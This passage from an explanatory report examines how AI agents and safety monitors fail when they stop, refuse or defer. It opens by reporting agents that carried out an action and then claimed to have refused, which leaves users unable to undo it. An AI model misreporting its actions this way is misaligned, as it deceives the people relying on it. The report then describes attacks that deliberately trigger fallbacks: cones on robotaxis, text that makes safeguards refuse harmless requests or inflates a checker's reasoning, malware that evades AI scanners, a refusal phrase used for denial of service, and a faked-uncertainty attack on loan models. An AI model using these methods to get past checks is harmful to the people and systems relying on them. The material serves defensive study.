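| Action taken | Action followed by a refusal, 2.6% | No stop, 19.7% |

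Taking an action and then claiming to have refused is the most dangerous of these, because a user who believes nothing happened won't try to undo it. It was rare overall, but on tasks that called for an action, GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. The category probably also includes some honest agents, because the language model that judged the replies wasn't shown what the agent had done. An agent that canceled a flight and then truthfully reported a problem could have been counted too.

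Liu and colleagues counted a silent stop as a failure because, although it does no immediate harm, it gives the user nothing to act on. They considered counting it as a success. The best score on pairs would have been 74.7%, and Kimi K2.5, which stopped silently in 37.6% of these runs, would have risen from 33.5% to 57.6%.

The harm from halting depends partly on how long someone takes to resolve the problem, and nobody can start until they know about it. Suppose a fare is rising by $5 an hour when an agent fails to book a seat. If the agent reports this immediately and the user books the seat herself ten minutes later, the delay costs her less than a dollar. If she finds out after 20 hours, it costs her $100. Without a report, she may also assume that the agent crashed and run it again, which could repeat a payment that had already gone through.

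An agent that stops should explain why, report what it has done, and say what would allow it to continue. A check outside the model can supply part of this automatically. The program that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built must name the failed condition whenever it blocks an action. Without such checks, Llama 3.1 8B named the specific problem in only about half of the cases where it blocked a hazardous request. But the program runs only when the agent tries to use a tool, so if the agent gives up before that, the program doesn't record why.

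## When someone triggers the fallback on purpose

If a system stops when it is confused, anyone who can confuse it can stop it. If it asks people for help, an outsider can waste their time by triggering needless requests. False alarm rates from ordinary operation don't show how often an attacker can do this, because the attacker chooses what the system encounters. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one ordinary step in 10,000 may raise one every time somebody puts a particular object in front of it.

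An attacker may have any of three aims:

- Denying service: the attacker wants the system to stop working, for everyone or for one person.
- Forcing a weaker mode: the attacker wants the system to keep running on a fallback that is easier to defeat. If a door lock switches from face recognition to a four-digit code when its camera fails, a burglar who covers the camera only has to guess the code.
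- Wearing people down: the attacker causes so many alarms or requests that people start ignoring or approving them. In 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password kept triggering login approval requests until the contractor accepted one.

Coding agents may be vulnerable to the last of these. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, testers became less likely to reject a dangerous command as a session went on. Nobody was flooding them with requests on purpose, but an attacker might get the same effect by making an agent ask dozens of harmless questions first.

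### Traffic cones and driverless cars

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco to protest the use of the city as a testing ground. A car would flash its lights and stay put until someone removed the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, which attributes dozens of such incidents to the group. Waymo called the protests "vandalism" (KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*).

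The method needed no technical skill, but it did need people on the street. Mission Local (2023) followed four activists on bicycles one Saturday night as they stopped three cars in little more than an hour. Waymo was running about 100 cars at a time and Cruise about 300 at night, so this was less than 1% of the cars. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group also posted a TikTok video showing others how to do it.

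Neither company answered when NPR asked why a cone could disable a car. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, gave a possible reason: developers make the cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. Wan had worked on *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), which describes a way to find ordinary objects that make driving software give up a safe maneuver. The researchers write down conditions under which an object shouldn't change the car's plan, such as lying entirely outside its lane. A program then searches for scenes that meet these conditions but still make the software give up the maneuver. To guide the search, it measures how close the software comes to giving up in each scene. Earlier automated tests had looked only for driving that was too aggressive.

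Wan's research used open-source driving software, so it doesn't explain what the Waymo and Cruise cars did. But the test is useful to any developer because it finds needless stops without requiring the car to ignore anything really in its way.

Cones were still being used in attacks on driverless cars in late 2026. A man in Denver has blocked Waymo cars with his Toyota Corolla, trapped them with cones and thrown eggs at them, more than 30 times according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). He began when Waymo launched there in September (Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Because a human driver blocked this way would also have to stop, at least until they got out and moved the cones, the Denver incidents don't show whether a cone on the hood would still disable a car.

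Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a company representative put the total cost of the incidents at roughly $2,000, and that the district attorney's office didn't press charges because it saw no damage. That figure doesn't include the harm a stop can do to a passenger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in serious danger.

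Making cars less sensitive to cones would be a poor solution. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). One passenger said his car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). It would be safer to teach the car that a cone on its own hood doesn't mark a closed road, or to have a remote worker check the camera picture.

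### Making safeguards reject harmless requests

Many companies put a safeguard in front of a language model to reject unsafe requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could make such safeguards reject harmless requests. They assumed the attacker could slip a short piece of text into the template that a user's software adds to every request, for instance by exploiting a flaw in that software. The service would then refuse nearly everything the user asked.

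The researchers made Llama Guard 3, a safeguard whose inner workings are public, reject more than 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters of ordinary English words. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than its predecessors. When the researchers inserted the text at a random position, the attack worked 84% of the time on Llama Guard 3, compared with 54% on the first Llama Guard.

GPT-4o was much more resistant. The researchers couldn't inspect its inner workings, which makes attacks harder. But when they attacked Llama Guard 3 under the same limitation, they could still make it reject 85% of requests, compared with less than 16% for GPT-4o. Text they had developed against Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models with better reasoning are less affected by text that makes little sense.

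But better reasoning creates a different weakness. Many agents, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, now have a second language model check each action before they carry it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in material an agent might read, such as a web page or file, to make the checker's safety analysis extremely long. The agent can't safely continue until the checker finishes.

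The text was developed on one small model, but it also worked on eight others, including models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. It made the checkers produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. Six older methods, which mostly rely on distracting a model with unrelated work, increased output to at most 1.2 times the usual amount. In tests with complete agents, the longest delays were 18 to 148 times the normal delay. At 148 times, a check that usually takes two seconds would take almost five minutes. When several agents share a checker, one planted document can delay all of them.

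More capable checkers sometimes took even longer because they followed the planted structure more closely. If designers set a time limit, they must decide what the agent does when it runs out. If the agent goes ahead, the attacker gets past the check, and if it stops, the attacker has denied service. Designers could decide this separately for each action, letting the agent go ahead only with steps that are harmless or easy to undo.

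### When a refusal helps the attacker

Some attackers want a refusal because the system would otherwise catch them. Security companies use language models to examine suspicious files, and malware authors have begun adding text on forbidden subjects to their programs, apparently so that the model will refuse to read on. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) reported one case in June, and *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the security company ESET, described another. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) calls such techniques "AI-analysis evasion".

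If the scanner treats a file it refused to read as harmless, the refusal has put it in a weaker mode. In ESET's case, public reports don't identify any product that the trick defeated, according to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), so the evidence shows the attackers' intent but not that they succeeded. Even so, a refusal should lead to further examination and never count as a clean result.

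Anthropic created a similar problem when it published a phrase that made its Claude models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. As Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains, anyone who could get the phrase into a document or support ticket that Claude would read could halt the work that depended on Claude. If the software resent the whole conversation with each request, one insertion would block every later request too. A customer could also use the phrase in their own sessions to avoid an automated compliance check. Anthropic had removed the behavior by May 2026.

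### Sending cases to the wrong helper

A system that has learned to defer sends each case to the decision-maker most likely to get it right. An attacker can therefore do harm by changing only who receives the case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a specialist who earns a fee for each case and whose partner steers more cases to them. An attacker could also overload one of the decision-makers.

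Montreuil and colleagues tested this on small photographs, which a program had to assign either to a model or to one of three simulated experts. Each expert was 94% accurate on its own categories, but one covered only a few. The attacks slightly changed a photograph to alter its assignment. The researchers assumed that these changes didn't affect the model's or the experts' answers.

Their defense, called SARD, trains the assigning program to give similar photographs similar assignments. For each possible choice $j$, it minimizes a loss of the form

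$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{r}{\rho},x,j\right) + \nu \sup_{x'}\big\|\Delta_r(x',j)-\Delta_r(x,j)\big\|.$$

The first term measures how badly the program's scores $r$, scaled by $\rho$, assign the original case $x$. The second term uses $\Delta_r(x,j)$, which lists how far $j$ is ahead of each alternative, and $x'$, which is any altered version of the case within a set distance. It measures the most that an attacker could change these leads, and $\nu$ sets its weight.

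| Accuracy | Earlier method | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that disrupts assignments | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The protection is substantial, but SARD loses 5.8 percentage points of accuracy when nobody is attacking. If all errors are equally bad, SARD is better overall only when more than about 15% of cases are under the first kind of attack, or 10% under the second. Those rates would be very high for most services. The loss is smaller on some tasks. When there was no attack, SARD was as accurate as the earlier method in a test on house prices and scored only half a point lower in one on detecting objects.

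SARD protects against small changes that mislead the assignment. It can't help against somebody who sends thousands of difficult cases, because the system would be right to pass those to a person.

### Institutions that fake uncertainty

A system's operator can also abuse its fallback. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting them. The lender labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them into a review so slow and demanding that many applicants give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender appears careful.

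To show that this is feasible, the researchers built an attack called Mirage, which lowers a model's confidence about a chosen group without changing its answers. The model trains normally on everyone else. For members of the group, the training pushes its probabilities toward

$$t(\ell) = \begin{cases}\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell \text{ is the right answer,}\\[2pt] \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

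where $C$ is the number of possible answers. With two answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the right one gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still favors the right answer, but a lender that requires 80% confidence will send every such application to review.

In the loan experiment, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The model's accuracy for them was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

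Confidential Guardian checks calibration instead, meaning whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is right 94% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, it is far too unsure of itself. The auditor sorts cases into bins by confidence and calculates for each bin $B_m$

$$\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|,$$

the gap between accuracy and average confidence. Looking at each bin matters because the group made up only 2% of the loan data. The average gap over all cases rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, while the gap in the bin that Mirage targeted was 11%. It wasn't larger probably because that bin also contained applicants about whom the model was genuinely unsure.

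A dishonest lender could show the auditor a different model or invent the confidence scores. An honest one may not want to reveal its model at all. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else, deals with both problems:

1. The lender commits to its model, which works like putting it in a sealed envelope. It can't change the model afterwards, and the auditor can't see it.
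2. The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the scores came from the committed model.
4. The lender proves whether the gap in every bin is below a public limit, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case, so an audit of 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. For a larger model that estimated age from photographs of faces, the proof took 333 seconds per photograph, so 10,000 photographs would take more than five weeks.

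The check works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A failed check also doesn't prove bad intent, since many models built in good faith are poorly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

A lender can pass the audit and still discriminate. It could use a different model for real applicants unless it had to supply a proof with each decision. Or it could keep the audited model and make the review slower for some people than for others. Regulators should also compare how many people in each group the lender sends to review, how long they wait and how many give up.

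### Defenses and what they cost

Defending against this by making the monitor harder to trigger will usually make it miss more real danger. With either of two defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested, the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack. In 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, it would miss at least 70 unsafe requests and reject at least 990 harmless ones.

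Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 real dangers in a million steps, and a stricter version catches only 80 but also resists 60% of deliberate triggers. If $A$ is the number of deliberate triggers, $C$ the cost of a missed danger and $k$ the cost of a fallback, the stricter version is better only if $0.6Ak > 15C$, or

$$A > 25\,\frac{C}{k}.$$

When a missed danger is 10,000 times as bad as a fallback, this takes 250,000 deliberate triggers. When it is only 50 times as bad, 1,250 are enough. (This ignores ordinary false alarms, which the stricter monitor would also reduce.)

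Making each fallback shorter and less disruptive is usually the better defense, because it limits the damage without reducing what the monitor detects. If a remote worker can release a trapped car after 5 minutes instead of 30, the cone that stopped it does about a sixth of the harm. Software can clear a planted phrase from a model's conversation history and continue, as Frichette recommends. Attackers may also lose interest when they can achieve little.

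For fallbacks that are still disruptive, the system can require independent evidence. If two separate monitors each catch 95% of dangers and both must raise an alarm, an attacker has to trigger both, but the share of missed dangers rises from 5% to almost 10%. A car can avoid most of that loss of protection by slowing down after one alarm and stopping in its lane only after both. The evidence has to be independent because, if both monitors use the same camera, covering the lens may set them both off.

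Sending every suspicious case to a person protects against forced refusals but makes it easier to overwhelm the reviewers. If an attacker submits 10,000 files that a scanner refuses to read, an analyst who spends five minutes on each will need more than 800 hours. Olejnik recommends marking such a file "assessment incomplete", trying a tool that doesn't use a language model, and handling each file separately so that one refusal can't stop the whole batch. A commenter in *Where are the token level LLM kill switches*, an online discussion of built-in stop phrases, adds that a stop triggered by one of these phrases should have its own error code, so whoever runs the scanner can see that something unusual happened.

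Limiting how many fallbacks one source can trigger also helps, as long as the system doesn't ignore the source once it reaches the limit. Otherwise an attacker could use up the limit with harmless triggers and then send something dangerous. It is safer to set aside the document or account that keeps triggering fallbacks and let everyone else continue. This works less well on the street, where many alarms from one place may mean there is a real fire.

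Spare human capacity helps most against attackers who have to act in person. In the earlier example, the fleet's 20 helpers could handle 40 requests a minute and normally received 13, so an attacker would have to cause 27 more every minute to use up the spare capacity. Four people on bicycles can't place cones fast enough to do that, but a program can easily send that many requests to an online service, so such a service also needs to limit requests from each source. Spare capacity also disappears when something else goes wrong. The San Francisco power outage overloaded Waymo's helpers without any attacker, and in those conditions a few extra requests could delay help for cars blocking an ambulance.
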